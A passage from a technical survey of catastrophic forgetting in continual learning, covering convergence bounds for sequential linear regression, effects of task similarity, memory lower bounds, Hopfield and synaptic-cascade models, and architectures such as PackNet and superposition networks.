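Evron and colleagues use the same geometry to show that a single pass through a sequence of tasks can erase almost everything the model learned. In their example, consecutive tasks are similar, which keeps the weights far from the joint solution. Most of the tasks are close to the first and almost at right angles to the last, so the error that remains at the end affects nearly all of them. If squared errors are scaled to a maximum of 1, the average over k tasks can come within a constant multiple of 1/√k of that maximum.

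The result changes if the tasks recur. Evron and colleagues prove that under a fixed cycle of T tasks, worst-case forgetting after k rounds of training is at most T²/√k, which tends to zero as k grows. If the learner instead draws a task at random each time, expected forgetting is at most 9(d − r)/k, where d is the number of weights and r is the average number of independent examples per task. Nothing in the loss protects old tasks in either case, so forgetting need not persist under repeated sequential training. But both results depend on recurring tasks bringing back the old data, so they don't show that a model can keep a task it never sees again.

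Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025), in *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back*, separated the effect of random order from that of repetition. They shuffled the tasks and presented each only once. Expected forgetting, averaged over the tasks seen so far, still tends to zero as the sequence grows, for any collection of jointly solvable tasks. After k tasks it is at most the smaller of

7/(k − 1)^¼ and (d − r + 1)/(k − 1)

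in units set by the size of the data and of the correct weights. Random order prevents the slow drift that ruins the rotating sequence. Later tasks keep pulling the weights toward the joint solution from many directions, and this improves old answers too.

These limits are loose for short sequences of tasks. In the same units, forgetting can never exceed 0.5, because projections never move the weights farther from the joint solution. The first limit falls below 0.5 only after about 38,000 tasks. The second falls below 0.5 once there are about twice as many tasks as weights, if each task has only a few examples.

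Two 2026 papers improved these limits by analyzing an old method for solving linear equations. In 1937 Stefan Kaczmarz proposed taking one equation at a time and moving to the nearest point that satisfies it, which is what the sequential learner does when each task has one example. For equations drawn at random, the 2025 analysis showed that the error falls at least as fast as 1/k^¼. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Randomized Kaczmarz and SGD with Greedy Step Size* (2026) improved this to 1/k^¾. In *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm* (2026), Dereziński and Dong then presented a proof of 1/k, the best possible rate. They report that two AI models produced the proof, with Gemini finding a connection to functional analysis and ChatGPT using it to prove the missing inequality.

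*Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (Schliserman and Koren, October 2026) gave a simpler proof and applied it to forgetting. For linear regression tasks drawn independently at random, expected forgetting after k tasks is at most 10/k in the units above, regardless of the number of weights. This limit becomes informative after 20 tasks instead of tens of thousands. Independent draws can repeat a task, but rarely do when the pool of tasks is very large. The paper also covers linear classification, where the limit is larger by a factor that grows with the square of log k.

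Yu (2026), in *Tight Convergence Bounds for the Classical Kaczmarz Method*, explains why cycling through the equations in a fixed order is faster than choosing them at random when they are only weakly correlated. One cycle solves the system if every pair of equations is either parallel or orthogonal, which matches the condition for zero forgetting between two tasks.

Based on the 2025 result, Evron and colleagues warn that testing a continual learning method on tasks in random order can make it look better than it is, because random order alone may reduce forgetting. Many standard tests use random order, including those that scramble the pixels of images differently for each task. Evron and colleagues cite experiments by Lesort and colleagues in which forgetting shrank over long random sequences even with ordinary training. Real tasks often change gradually, and the rotating example shows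 how harmful gradual change can be.

### How similar the tasks are

Doan and colleagues conclude that forgetting increases as two tasks become more aligned. Evron and colleagues find that forgetting after one pass is greatest when the angle between the tasks is intermediate, and small when the tasks are nearly identical. Both analyze linear models, or networks that behave like them, so the disagreement must come from the analysis.

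In Doan and colleagues' formula, forgetting depends on the overlap between the tasks' gradients and on how much of the new task remains to be learned. Their conclusion about similarity comes from an upper limit on forgetting that tracks the overlap and treats the amount left to learn as a separate factor. In the two-weight model, the overlap is cos θ and the amount left to learn is sin θ. As the tasks align, the overlap approaches 1 but the amount left to learn approaches zero, so their product also approaches zero. Alignment therefore allows forgetting but does not make it large. Doan and colleagues note that a model that already predicts the new task correctly has nothing to learn and so forgets nothing.

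Repeating the tasks reduces the worst angle. It is 45° after one cycle, and after n cycles it is the angle whose squared sine equals 1/(2n), which is about 13° for ten cycles. Dissimilar tasks cause large errors at first, but these shrink quickly because each cycle moves the weights a long way toward the joint solution. Similar tasks cause small errors that shrink slowly. Whether similarity helps or harms therefore depends on how often the tasks recur.

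Experiments support the result for a single pass. *Formalizing Forgetting* (Cao, Cheng and Shen, 2026) reports that Ramasesh and colleagues saw the most forgetting in neural networks when the similarity between tasks was intermediate. Lee and colleagues derived the same pattern for a network with one hidden layer that learns to imitate another network. Lin and colleagues found that in some linear models the best order alternates between dissimilar tasks, which fits the contrast between the gradual rotation and the direct jump to 90°.

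The analysis so far assumes that one set of weights can solve all the tasks, so similar inputs have compatible answers. When the answers can conflict, input similarity alone is a poor predictor of forgetting.

### Wide networks with shared or separate outputs

Shan, Li and Sompolinsky (2025), in *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks*, developed a theory of deep nonlinear networks that accounts for the tasks' target outputs. It covers networks that have very many units per layer and fit each task perfectly. The training objective also penalizes large weights and large changes from the previous weights. The simplest results apply when the penalty on changes is as strong as it can be while the network still fits the new data.

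In the first version, all tasks share the same output weights. When the layers are extremely wide, learning barely changes the hidden layers, so a simplified theory treats them as fixed and lets training adjust only the output weights. Forgetting of task 1 after task 2 is then

F = 2(γ_RF − γ_rule)

The first quantity, relevant-feature similarity, measures how much the tasks rely on the same features of their inputs. The second, rule similarity, measures how similarly they use those features. F is the squared error on task 1's training data, scaled so that always outputting zero would give a score of 1.

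If both tasks use the same images, relevant-feature similarity is 1. When the labels are also the same, rule similarity is 1 and F is 0. When the labels are unrelated, rule similarity is 0 and F is 2, twice the error of a network that always answers zero. Tasks that rely on entirely different features score near zero on both measures and barely interfere with each other. McCloskey and Cohen's addition problems were close to the worst case because they had similar inputs but different answers.

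Shan and colleagues tested the formula on tasks built from photographs, varying how many images two tasks shared and how many of the shared images changed labels. The formula accurately predicted forgetting. Input overlap, ignoring labels, had no independent effect on forgetting.

Shan and colleagues also found that over longer sequences of tasks, forgetting of the first task rose and then leveled off. It leveled off quickly when consecutive tasks were similar enough to cause little immediate forgetting, but built up slowly over many tasks when they were dissimilar. Deeper networks, with up to nine hidden layers, forgot less after one new task than shallower ones did. In the sequences that were followed further, however, their forgetting kept accumulating for longer, so the final level changed much less with depth than the forgetting after one task did.

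In the second version, the tasks share hidden layers, but each task has its own output weights. With enough hidden units, the network can avoid forgetting altogether by keeping the hidden weights fixed and learning new output weights for each task. Because the shared weights don't change, this success provides little evidence about whether sharing weights makes forgetting unavoidable.

The outcome becomes less comfortable when a task has more examples than the hidden layer has units. Let α now stand for the number of training examples per task divided by the number of hidden units. For two tasks and one hidden layer, under the strongest preference for small changes, the theory predicts three outcomes:

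- Below α = 1, new output weights can fit the second task by themselves. The network forgets nothing and usually generalizes well, although generalization breaks down as α approaches 1.
- Between α = 1 and a critical value, the hidden weights have to change, but they do so only in ways that leave the old answers intact. The network still forgets nothing and fits the new training data perfectly, yet it fails completely on new examples of the second task.
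- Above the critical value, the network learns the second task in a way that generalizes, and it partly forgets the first.

The critical value is 1/γ², where γ is a combined measure of the tasks' similarity that ranges from −1 to 1. The critical value is about 1.4 when γ = 0.84 and about 3.7 when γ = 0.52. If γ is negative, the network never reaches the third outcome, however many examples it has.

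Shan and colleagues call the middle outcome catastrophic anterograde interference, in which old learning ruins new learning. It is an extreme case of what Chaudhry and colleagues call intransigence. It would look like a complete success on a test that measured only retention. The failure depends on the very strong preference for small changes, so it reflects how the network trains as well as how its weights are shared.

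### When the assumptions fail

Most of these results assume that a single set of weights can solve all the tasks. That is plausible when a network has many more weights than examples, but not when the tasks contradict each other. Evron and colleagues note that forgetting may then be useful, because the new task corrects the old one.

Cao and colleagues allow each task to have different best weights. They measure forgetting by how much farther the weights end up from the earlier tasks' best weights, and prove upper bounds on it for losses with a simple bowl shape. As the amount of data per task grows, one part of the bound shrinks toward twice the average squared distance between the earlier tasks' best weights and those of the last task, which is zero only if they coincide. A second part, which comes from noise in the individual examples, grows with the amount of data. Because these are upper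 bounds rather than predictions, they cannot reproduce the finding that forgetting is worst when tasks are moderately similar.

The linear theory also assumes that the learner trains on each task until the error is zero. Stopping sooner reduces forgetting in the two-weight model. If training on task 2 covers only half the distance to its solution, the error on task 1 after the first cycle is also halved. At 45° it is 0.25 instead of 0.5, but an error of 0.35 remains on task 2. Shorter training therefore preserves more of task 1 but learns less of task 2, and alternating frequently between short bouts comes close to joint training. Cao and colleagues analyze a single pass through each task's data, and in their experiments, image classifiers trained on less data per task had higher final accuracy and forgot less. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's network also forgot less after one pass per task than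 after five.

Linearity matters most. In a linear model, the solutions of a task form a flat or convex set, and repeated projection onto such sets leads to a point they share. Schliserman, Buzaglo and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks*, show that this can fail in a nonlinear model with only four weights and two tasks. The output is

f(x) = (u₁² − v₁²)x₁ + (u₂² − v₂²)x₂

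where u₁, v₁, u₂ and v₂ are the weights. Each task has one example, and the output has to be at least 1 on both. The inputs are approximately (1/9, 1) and (1/9, −1). Raising u₁ to slightly more than 3 and leaving the others at zero solves both tasks.

The learner starts with all weights at zero and always moves to the nearest solution of the current task. For the first task, that solution sets u₂ to about 1, a much smaller change than raising u₁ to 3. The second task needs the opposite sign on x₂, so the learner changes u₂ and v₂ until the output is right. The output for the first task is then about −1. Returning to the first task corrects that output but makes the second task's output wrong. No matter how often the learner repeats both tasks, it never changes u₁ and always gets one task wrong.

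If the two tasks were trained jointly, with all the weights starting at small positive values, they would push u₂ and v₂ in nearly opposite directions, and the pushes would almost cancel. Both tasks would push u₁ upward, so it would grow until it solved them. The four weights can therefore solve both tasks, and the failure comes from solving one task at a time with the smallest possible change to the weights. Schliserman and colleagues show that this failure doesn't depend on one exact choice of data or a particular task order. Similar constructions also make learners that start from random weights fail.

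Given this result, cycling through the tasks does not offer the reassurance it does in the linear case. But Schliserman and colleagues also prove that a learner that starts close enough to a joint solution will converge to one, whether the tasks come in cyclic or random order. They suggest that large pretrained models may often start this close, because their error on a new task is often small before they train on it. The required closeness depends on how sharply the output curves as the weights change. The proof also requires smooth units, which excludes the common ReLU because it has a sharp corner at zero.

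## Mathematical limits on memory

The theorems discussed so far mostly concern gradient descent or idealized versions of it. Two others apply to every possible learner, regardless of its design or training method. They are the strongest impossibility results on the subject, so if forgetting is necessary, they should prove it.

### Staying within the set of solutions

In *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-HARD*, Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020) model a learner that carries its current weights and any extra information, such as stored examples, from task to task. After each task, it updates both using only the new task's data. Weights count as solving a task if they meet a yes-or-no criterion, such as keeping the average error below some tolerance.

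Each task has a set of weight settings that solve it. A learner has retained every task so far if its weights lie in the intersection of those tasks' sets. In the two-weight model, every point on the line w₁ + w₂ = 1 solves task A, and every point with w₁ = 0 solves task B. The lines cross at (0, 1). Plain gradient descent ended at (0, 0.5), which solves task B but not task A. Knoblauch and colleagues call a learner optimal if it stays in the intersection after every task, for every possible sequence of tasks.

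An optimal learner must therefore find a point that lies both in the old intersection and in the new task's set. Any procedure that can always find such a point can also determine whether the two sets meet, so optimal learning is at least as hard as deciding whether they do. For some kinds of sets this decision is NP-hard, which means that an efficient method for it would also solve many other problems that have no known efficient method. Knoblauch and colleagues apply this to polytopes, which are flat-sided shapes. Their example is a linear model that must come within ε of every correct answer. Each training example confines the weights to a strip between two parallel planes, and the intersection of a task's strips is a polytope. Knoblauch and colleagues conclude that the problem is at least as hard for neural networks, because their solution sets have more complicated shapes.

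The linear example only weakly supports the claim that finding a common solution is hard. Finding a point that satisfies a list of linear inequalities is linear programming, which known algorithms solve in polynomial time, so a learner that kept the old inequalities could find a common solution efficiently. The hard problems about polytopes, such as listing every corner of an intersection, require more than finding a single point. The claim is better supported for neural networks, because fitting even a tiny network to one data set can be NP-hard. But this difficulty is not specific to learning in sequence, since joint training has to find a point in the same intersection. In practice, joint training usually succeeds on the tasks that sequential training forgets.

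In *The Ideal Continual Learner*, Peng, Giampouras and Vidal (2023) respond to the hardness result by assuming that the tasks share a solution, so there is no need to decide whether one exists. Their learner keeps every weight setting that solves all the tasks so far and searches only those settings for solutions to the next task, so it never forgets. They call it "ideal" because nobody can yet compute such sets of solutions for general networks.

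### What "perfect memory" requires

The second theorem of Knoblauch and colleagues states that an optimal learner needs perfect memory. Two weight settings are equivalent if they solve exactly the same tasks, out of all the tasks that might come. A learner has perfect memory if it can use its weights and any extra information it stores to reconstruct at least one setting from each group of equivalent settings that solve every task so far. It can discard the old data as long as it can still do this.

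If the learner loses track of one group and later tasks rule out all the others, the only remaining solutions are in the lost group, and the learner cannot know that they also solve the old tasks. The proof therefore assumes that the possible tasks are varied enough that, for each group, some finite sequence of them rules out everything else. It also assumes that the learner's record contains only solutions that still work and never regains one that it has dropped. A learner whose future tasks were sure to resemble its past ones could manage with less memory.

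In linear regression, Peng and colleagues show how to meet the requirement. The learner stores one solution and a list of independent directions in which the weights can move without changing any old answer. In the two-weight model, it would store the point (0.5, 0.5) and the direction (1, −1) after task A, and only the point (0, 1) after task B. The record never grows, because a new task can only remove directions, but it starts out very large. A linear model with a million weights, trained on a thousand independent examples, has 999,000 free directions, each a list of a million numbers.

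Orthogonal gradient descent instead stores the directions in which the weights must not move, a list that starts short and grows. Peng and colleagues prove that in linear regression it also reaches a solution to all the tasks. Both methods use every weight for every input and forget nothing, so perfect memory is compatible with shared weights. The theorem rules out a learner that retains everything while keeping too little information. It counts exceeding the tolerance even slightly as forgetting, so it doesn't show whether the loss has to be large.

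### A lower bound in bits

Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022), in *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning*, measure how much a learner has to store. Their learner knows that the right answers come from some function in a given collection, called the hypothesis class. The bound uses four quantities:

- k is the number of tasks.
- d is the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which the class contains every possible combination of yes-or-no labels. It measures how flexible the class is.
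- b is the number of bits needed to write down one input.
- ε is the largest error rate allowed on any task.

During each task, the learner can use unlimited examples and computation. Before the next task, everything it keeps, including the weights, must fit in a fixed number of bits. At the end, it must produce a function whose error is at most ε on every task, with a success rate of at least 99%. A single function in the class solves all the tasks perfectly.

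Chen and colleagues prove that for some hypothesis classes, any learner that sees each task once needs on the order of kdb/ε bits of memory. A function that solves all the tasks takes only about db bits to write down, so a learner can have enough memory to store the solution but far too little to find it.

The proof models the learner as a chain of people passing messages. Alice runs the learner on the first k tasks and sends the contents of its memory to Bob, who continues with one more task. The argument fails with only these two people. Alice could send one function that fits her tasks, using about db bits, and Bob could correct it wherever it disagrees with his own task, which he can see in full. But the corrected function might take a vast number of bits to write down, and a real learner would have to store it. Chen and colleagues therefore add Charlie, who has to label a test input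 using only Bob's message, so the memory limit applies to the final function too.

A simplified case shows why the messages must be long. There are k tables, each with d rows and kd columns, and every row has one special square. Each of Alice's tasks contains the special squares of one table, all labeled 1. Bob's task contains half the squares in each row of just one of the tables, never the special one, all labeled 0. Charlie gets a square from Bob's table that is either special or one of those Bob saw, and has to say which.

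Before Bob's task, a learner could answer 1 to everything and never be wrong. Bob's task makes the special squares of one table matter, and Alice couldn't have known which table. If Alice's message is much shorter than kd bits, Bob learns almost nothing from it about any particular special square. He then has to describe which squares had the label 0. A row has kd squares, so this also takes on the order of kd bits, which means one of the two messages has to be long.

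The full proof replaces the special squares with lines in a large grid. Without this change, Alice could describe each square's position roughly, in a few bits, and Charlie would still usually answer correctly. Describing a line takes about b bits. The factor 1/ε comes from packing many tables into each of Alice's tasks, so that getting even one table badly wrong would exceed the small permitted error rate.

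Chen and colleagues interpret the bound as meaning that a learner essentially needs a new device for each task. But the bound is on the number of bits, however the learner arranges them, so a lookup table or a set of separate networks faces the same limit as one large network with shared weights. Like the theorems of Knoblauch and colleagues, the bound describes worst cases, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such bounds do not always predict how hard a problem is in practice.

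A limit on storage capacity does not explain, for example, the forgetting in McCloskey and Cohen's addition network. Writing out its 17 "ones" facts takes about 220 bits, at four bits for each digit and five for each answer. Even at one bit per connection, the network could have held more than ten times that.

### More passes, less memory

The learner needs considerably less memory if it can go through the sequence of tasks more than once. Chen and colleagues give an algorithm that makes c passes and needs about (k/ε)^(2/c)·db bits, multiplied by a factor that depends on c and on logarithms of the other quantities. The algorithm works for every hypothesis class and is based on boosting, which combines many imperfect predictors into a good one.

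On the first pass, the learner collects a modest random sample from across the tasks, fits a function to it and stores the function. Each later pass does the same with a sample weighted toward examples that the stored functions got wrong. To weight the sample, the learner runs the stored functions on each example as it arrives and accepts the example with a probability that depends on how many got it wrong, so it doesn't have to record these examples in advance. The final answer is a majority vote of the c functions.

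For k = 100 tasks and an allowed error of ε = 1%, k/ε is 10,000. In one pass, the hardest classes require memory on the order of 10,000 times db. Up to logarithmic factors, the leading factor is 10,000^(2/4), or 100, with four passes and 10 with eight. With about 37 passes, the learner needs little more memory than it would for a single task.

This reduction in memory depends on the vote. Chen and colleagues prove that, for some classes, c passes can reduce the memory by at most a factor of roughly c³ if the final answer has to be one function from the class itself. The algorithm also relies on seeing the old data again, as do the results for recurring tasks in linear models.

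### An overloaded Hopfield network

These theorems give the amount of memory a learner needs, but they don't cover what happens to its old knowledge when the memory runs out. One example is the Hopfield network, an associative memory in which all stored patterns share every weight. It has N units with values of +1 or −1, and a weight between every pair. To store a pattern, the network multiplies the values of each pair of units in that pattern, divides the product by N, and adds the result to the weight between them. To recall a pattern, it starts from a damaged copy and repeatedly sets each unit to the sign of its total weighted input, until no unit changes.

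When the network is in a stored pattern, that pattern contributes an input of size 1 to each unit, pushing it toward its correct value. The other patterns add random inputs, whose typical combined size is √(P/N) for P patterns stored in N units. At P = 0.138N, this is 0.37, so the random input outweighs the stored pattern's input in only about 0.4% of units, or about four in a network of 1,000. But each wrong unit adds to the random input of all the others. *Learning About Learning* (2026) describes how, beyond this load, a few wrong units can set off an avalanche of errors that ruins the whole recall.

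All the patterns in a Hopfield network are equally strong and face equal noise, so they all fail at about the same load. *Thermodynamics of Forgetting in a Bounded Hopfield Network* (Lepre, 2026) describes this collapse as closely related to catastrophic forgetting in networks that learn tasks in sequence, but the two have different causes. A network trained by backpropagation loses old answers because new ones replace them, whereas a Hopfield network collapses because it keeps every old pattern at full strength as more are added. Its weights are a plain sum, so the order of the patterns makes no difference, and storing them all together would cause the same collapse.

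The critical load also depends on the model's design. According to *Transient dynamics of associative memory models* (2025), generalized versions of the model can store a number of patterns that grows as a power of N. The paper also argues that even the original model's collapse is not catastrophic if one considers the network's activity before it settles as well as its final state.

### Clipping the weights

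In 1986 Giorgio Parisi proposed a small change to the Hopfield rule. Each new pattern still moves every weight up or down by a fixed step, but a weight that would go above A or below −A stops at that limit.

Limiting the range of a weight erases old information. Suppose each step has size 1, the limits are ±3 and a weight stands at 1. An old pattern moves it to either 2 or 0. If the next three patterns all push it upward, it ends at 3 either way, and nobody can tell from the weight which way the old pattern moved it. Without the limits it would end at 5 or 3, and later patterns would never remove that difference.

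In Parisi's simulations, with a suitable limit on the weights, a network of N units never collapsed and could always recall about the last 0.04N patterns. With 1,000 units, that means the latest 40, however many came before. Under the original rule, a network of that size can hold up to about 138 patterns, but loses them all if more are added. *Forgetting leads to chaos in attractor networks* (2021) notes that rules of this kind make forgetting gradual but generally reduce capacity substantially. The network it studies has about a fifth of the capacity of the model it uses for comparison.

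Lepre analyzes how the old patterns fade. The noise is the same for patterns of every age, but the signal weakens. If xN patterns have arrived since a given one, its strength relative to the newest is approximately

(8/π²) exp(−π²x/(8A²))

except for very recent patterns, for which the exact formula has further terms. Here A is in units where each step has size 1/√N. A larger limit makes the signal last longer but also increases the noise, and the best compromise is A ≈ 0.35. At that value, a pattern 0.04N back still has about 54% of the newest one's strength. When A exceeds about 0.755, the network can no longer recall even recent patterns. A single number in the update rule therefore decides whether a network with the same units and connections forgets gradually or retains nothing.

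### Synapses that work on several timescales

Biological synapses, the connections between nerve cells, also have limited strength. Benna and Fusi (2015), in *Computational principles of biological memory*, call ignoring this limit a fatal flaw of the optimistic estimates from the 1980s. Daniel Amit and Stefano Fusi showed in 1994 how severe the consequences of this limit are. Later studies usually estimate how long an ideal observer, who can read every synapse, could detect the trace of one memory beneath the noise of the others. This may overestimate what a network could recall.

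Take S synapses, each of which is either weak or strong, and suppose that each new memory resets a synapse with probability q. A larger q makes a stronger initial trace, but later memories erase it faster. After t more memories, the ratio of signal to noise is roughly

q√S · exp(−qt)

and the trace is detectable until this falls to 1, at t ≈ ln(q√S)/q. With a million synapses and q = 0.1, the initial ratio is 100, but the memory lasts for only about 45 others. With q = 0.0027, it lasts for nearly 370, but the initial ratio is only 2.7. This is the stability–plasticity dilemma in a single number. If q stays fixed, the lifetime grows only with the logarithm of S. Reducing q as the network grows raises this to √S, but makes every new memory faint.

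In 2005, Fusi, Drew and Abbott proposed the cascade model as a way around the dilemma. As *Fractals in the Nervous System* (2009) describes it, each synapse is still either weak or strong, but each strength has a chain of internal states that differ in how readily the synapse switches. Synapses in the most changeable states record a new memory strongly, while those deeper in the chain preserve earlier ones. The memory trace fades approximately as 1/t instead of exponentially. It starts at about √S times the noise level, so it isn't faint at first, and it reaches the noise level after about √S memories.

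Benna and Fusi went further by letting the fast and slow parts of a synapse affect each other. They compare a synapse to a row of beakers joined by tubes. The liquid level in the first beaker is the strength of the synapse, and a new memory adds or removes liquid there. Each beaker is twice as large as the one before, and each tube is half as wide. The change therefore spreads into slower and slower beakers, which also feed back into the faster ones. As a result, the memory trace fades as 1/√t. If it starts near √S times the noise level, where S is the number of synapses, it sinks to that level only after a number of new memories nearly proportional to S.

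The table leaves out constant factors, so its last column shows only the relative scale.

| Type of synapse | How the trace fades | Initial strength | Memories retained | With a million synapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two strengths, changes readily | Exponentially | √S | log S | 14 |
| Two strengths, changes rarely | Exponentially | Constant | √S | 1,000 |
| Cascade | 1/t | √S | √S | 1,000 |
| Connected beakers | 1/√t | Nearly √S | S/log S | 72,000 |

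Benna and Fusi estimate that the change from √S to nearly S could increase capacity almost ten-million-fold in a human brain, which has roughly 10¹⁴ synapses. The extra beakers add memory of their own, but the number each synapse needs grows only with the logarithm of the longest lifetime. In simulations that limited each beaker to 40 levels, the trace still faded approximately as 1/√t.

The fading cannot be much slower than 1/√t. A synapse's strength is the sum of all its past changes, each shrunk according to its age, and the spread of that strength depends on the sum of the squares of the shrunken changes. When changes fade as 1/√t, their squares fade as 1/t, and the sum of the squares grows only logarithmically. Under any slower power law, that sum would grow much faster, and the strength would soon reach its limits. So these synapses must forget, as any finite memory must, but they can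 do so over a very long time and without a sudden collapse.

The models also assume that strengthening and weakening balance out, and Benna and Fusi report that performance drops drastically when they don't. They further assume that memories are random and unrelated, and that the size of each change does not depend on whether the network already gives the right answer. *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024) cautions that real-world data violate some of these assumptions, so a network that learns related tasks from its own errors may not forget as slowly as the models do.

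## Experiments that change where a network stores what it learns

Benna and Fusi's synapses slow forgetting by changing what each connection can hold. Designers of artificial networks have more often changed where the network stores what it learns. Reducing how much the weights are shared usually reduces forgetting, as we would expect if shared weights cause catastrophic forgetting.

### Separate weights for each task

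The surest way to protect old weights is to stop changing them. Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, give each task its own network, which they call a column. Once a column has learned its task, its weights stay fixed. The next column starts from random weights, but its layers also receive input from the older columns. The activations of a layer in the new column are

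f(Wh + Uh′)

where h holds the activations of the layer below in the same column, h′ holds those of the layer below in the older columns, and f is the nonlinear step. Training on the new task adjusts only W and U. No connection runs from a new column to an old one, so new learning cannot affect old answers.

Old learning can still help with new tasks. Rusu and colleagues trained networks to play video games and compared their scores throughout training with those of an ordinary network that learned only the target game. On altered versions of Pong, a two-column network averaged 209% of the ordinary network's score. Fine-tuning, in which all the weights of a network trained on one version were trained further on another, gave 181%. On a wider range of Atari games, the two-column network averaged 132% and fine-tuning 133%. Some of the benefit on Pong did not come from earlier learning, because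 a two-column network whose first column had random weights still reached 134%.

The network grows with every task, although Rusu and colleagues found that it used only a fraction of the added capacity. Someone also has to specify which column to use. Because old columns never change, later learning cannot improve them.

Mallya and Lazebnik (2017), in *PackNet*, fit several tasks into a network of fixed size. They started with a network of about 134 million weights, trained to classify photographs from the ImageNet collection. In each layer they set the smallest half of the weights to zero, retrained the rest briefly to recover accuracy, and then froze them. They then trained the zeroed weights on a second task, such as recognizing models of car. Next they zeroed the smallest three-quarters of the second task's weights and repeated the process for a third and a fourth task. Later tasks use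 the weights of earlier ones but never change them. The researchers also recorded which task first used each weight, so that they could switch off all the weights added later when running an old task.

The error rate on ImageNet rose from 28.4% to 29.3% at the first pruning and then stayed the same. Accuracy suffered on the new tasks instead. The first pruning left 67 million free weights, the second task left 50 million, and the third left 37 million. The error rate on cars was 16.0% when cars were the first task after ImageNet, 18.3% when they were the second, and 19.9% when they were the third, compared with 14.0% for a separate network. In Chaudhry and colleagues' terms, the design replaces forgetting with intransigence. The four-task network takes up 595 megabytes, compared with 2,173 for four separate networks.

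Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020), in *Supermasks in Superposition*, leave the weights at their random starting values. For each task, they train a mask that determines which connections to keep and which to switch off. A large random network contains so many possible subnetworks that some of them perform well. On ImageNet classes divided into separate tasks, the masks reached an average accuracy of 89.6% with 195 megabytes of storage. The upper bound for comparison was 92.6%, with 100 times the storage of a single network.

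This method can also work without task labels at test time. The network applies a weighted blend of all the masks to an input, then calculates which mask would make the output more confident most quickly if its weight were increased, and uses that mask. If no mask stands out, the network treats the input as part of a new task and creates a new mask. One such calculation was often enough to find the right mask among 2,500 tasks. However, each task scrambled the pixels of handwritten digits differently, which probably makes these tasks easier to tell apart than most real ones.

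The tasks share the random weights, but everything the network learns is in the masks, and each task has its own mask. Wortsman and colleagues also tried storing the masks in a Hopfield network of fixed size. That puts the learned information back into shared weights, which have limited capacity.

These designs confirm that a network forgets only if training changes something its old answers depend on, but they don't show that such a change must cause forgetting.

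### One set of weights with a context signal

In *Superposition of many models into one*, Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues (2019) let every task use and change all the weights, but give the network a signal that identifies the task. In the simplest version, each task has its own random list of +1s and −1s, one for each input to a layer. The network multiplies the inputs by these values before applying the shared weights.

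Consider a unit with four inputs. Task 1 needs the weights (2, 1, 0, 1) and has the signs (+, +, +, +). Task 2 needs the weights (1, 2, 3, 2) and has the signs (+, −, +, −).

1. Multiplying each task's weights by its signs gives (2, 1, 0, 1) and (1, −2, 3, −2).
2. Adding these gives (3, −1, 3, −1), which is all the unit stores.
3. On task 1, the input (1, 1, 1, 1) keeps its signs, and the output is 3 − 1 + 3 − 1 = 4. This is correct, because 2 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 4.
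4. On task 2, the same input becomes (1, −1, 1, −1), and the output is 3 + 1 + 3 + 1 = 8. This is also correct, because 1 + 2 + 3 + 2 = 8.

Applying a task's signs a second time undoes them and recovers that task's weights. The other task's weights then have mixed signs, so their contributions tend to cancel, though not always exactly. On task 1, for example, the input (1, 1, 0, 0) should give 3 but gives 2.

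The general method uses rotations instead of signs. If Wₛ is the set of weights that task s needs and Cₛ is its rotation, the network stores the sum of all the WₛCₛ⁻¹, where Cₛ⁻¹ is the reverse rotation. Applying the rotation for task k to this sum gives

Wₖ + the sum of WₛCₛ⁻¹Cₖ over all the other tasks

The first term is the model for task k, and the rest is noise from the other tasks. In high dimensions, a randomly rotated vector is almost orthogonal to any fixed one, so each task adds little noise. An appendix to *Superposition of many models into one* shows that this noise averages zero and that, for a layer with M inputs, the typical noise from one task is about 1/√M of the signal. For K tasks of similar strength, the total noise is therefore about √((K − 1)/M) of the signal. With 50 tasks, the total is 62% of the signal for a layer with 128 inputs but only 15% for one with 2,048.

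The rotations selectively remove the interference described by the first-order formula. They make inputs from different tasks nearly orthogonal but leave the angles between inputs from the same task unchanged, so the network can still generalize within a task. But learning one task can no longer help much with the others, because whatever it adds to the weights acts as noise on them.

Cheung and colleagues trained networks on 50 sets of scrambled digits, one after another. With 2,048 units in each hidden layer, accuracy on the first set was almost unchanged after training on the other 49, while narrower networks forgot more. Final accuracy on the last ten sets averaged 97.6%, compared with 61.8% for an ordinary network. Their result is better evidence about shared weights than results from a network with frozen columns, because in their network every weight takes part in every answer, each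 new task changes all the weights, and the old data is never seen again.

The network needs a signal that identifies the task, though, and it has to store the signs. A list of signs adds M numbers per task for each layer, whereas an unrestricted rotation adds M², often as many as a separate network would need. Performance also depends on how finely the signal divides the data. In one test, pictures of clothing turned slightly further at every training step, completing a circle in 1,000 steps. Ten contexts per circle worked well, but a new random context at every step worked less well, probably because the network then had to store 1,000 models, each trained on less data.

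Cheng (2026), in *Context Channel Capacity*, claims that a network without a context signal must forget as much as possible, however it is trained. The main evidence comes from a hypernetwork, which generates another network's weights from a context signal. On digits learned two at a time, it reached 98.8% accuracy with no forgetting, and giving it the wrong context cut its accuracy by 97.6 percentage points.

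The experiment shows that this network relies on its context, but Cheng's own results contradict the general claim. An ordinary network lost 97.1 points on earlier pairs, while one that rehearsed stored examples, without any context signal, lost only 12.5. Cheng also notes that the hypernetwork's own weights are fixed after joint training, in which case its perfect retention does not test learning in sequence. A separate theorem in the paper proves only the weak claim about finite memory, that forgetting is unavoidable once there are more independent tasks than a network of fixed size can store.

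### Sparse Distributed Memory

French's activation sharpening used training to concentrate each input's activity in a few hidden units. Sparse Distributed Memory, which Pentti Kanerva introduced in 1988, uses only a few units for each input by design. Each of its many units has a fixed random address. To store an item, the memory finds the units whose addresses are close to the item's and adds the item to their contents. To recall an item, it finds the units close to the cue and sums their contents. Stored items near the cue contribute most to the result because they share many units with it, while distant items contribute little.

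Bricken, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner*, turned this memory into a trainable network with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit's incoming weights are its address, and its outgoing weights are its contents. Real images fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs, so fixed random addresses suit them badly, and this version learns the addresses too. Only the k most active units respond to an input, so only they learn from it.

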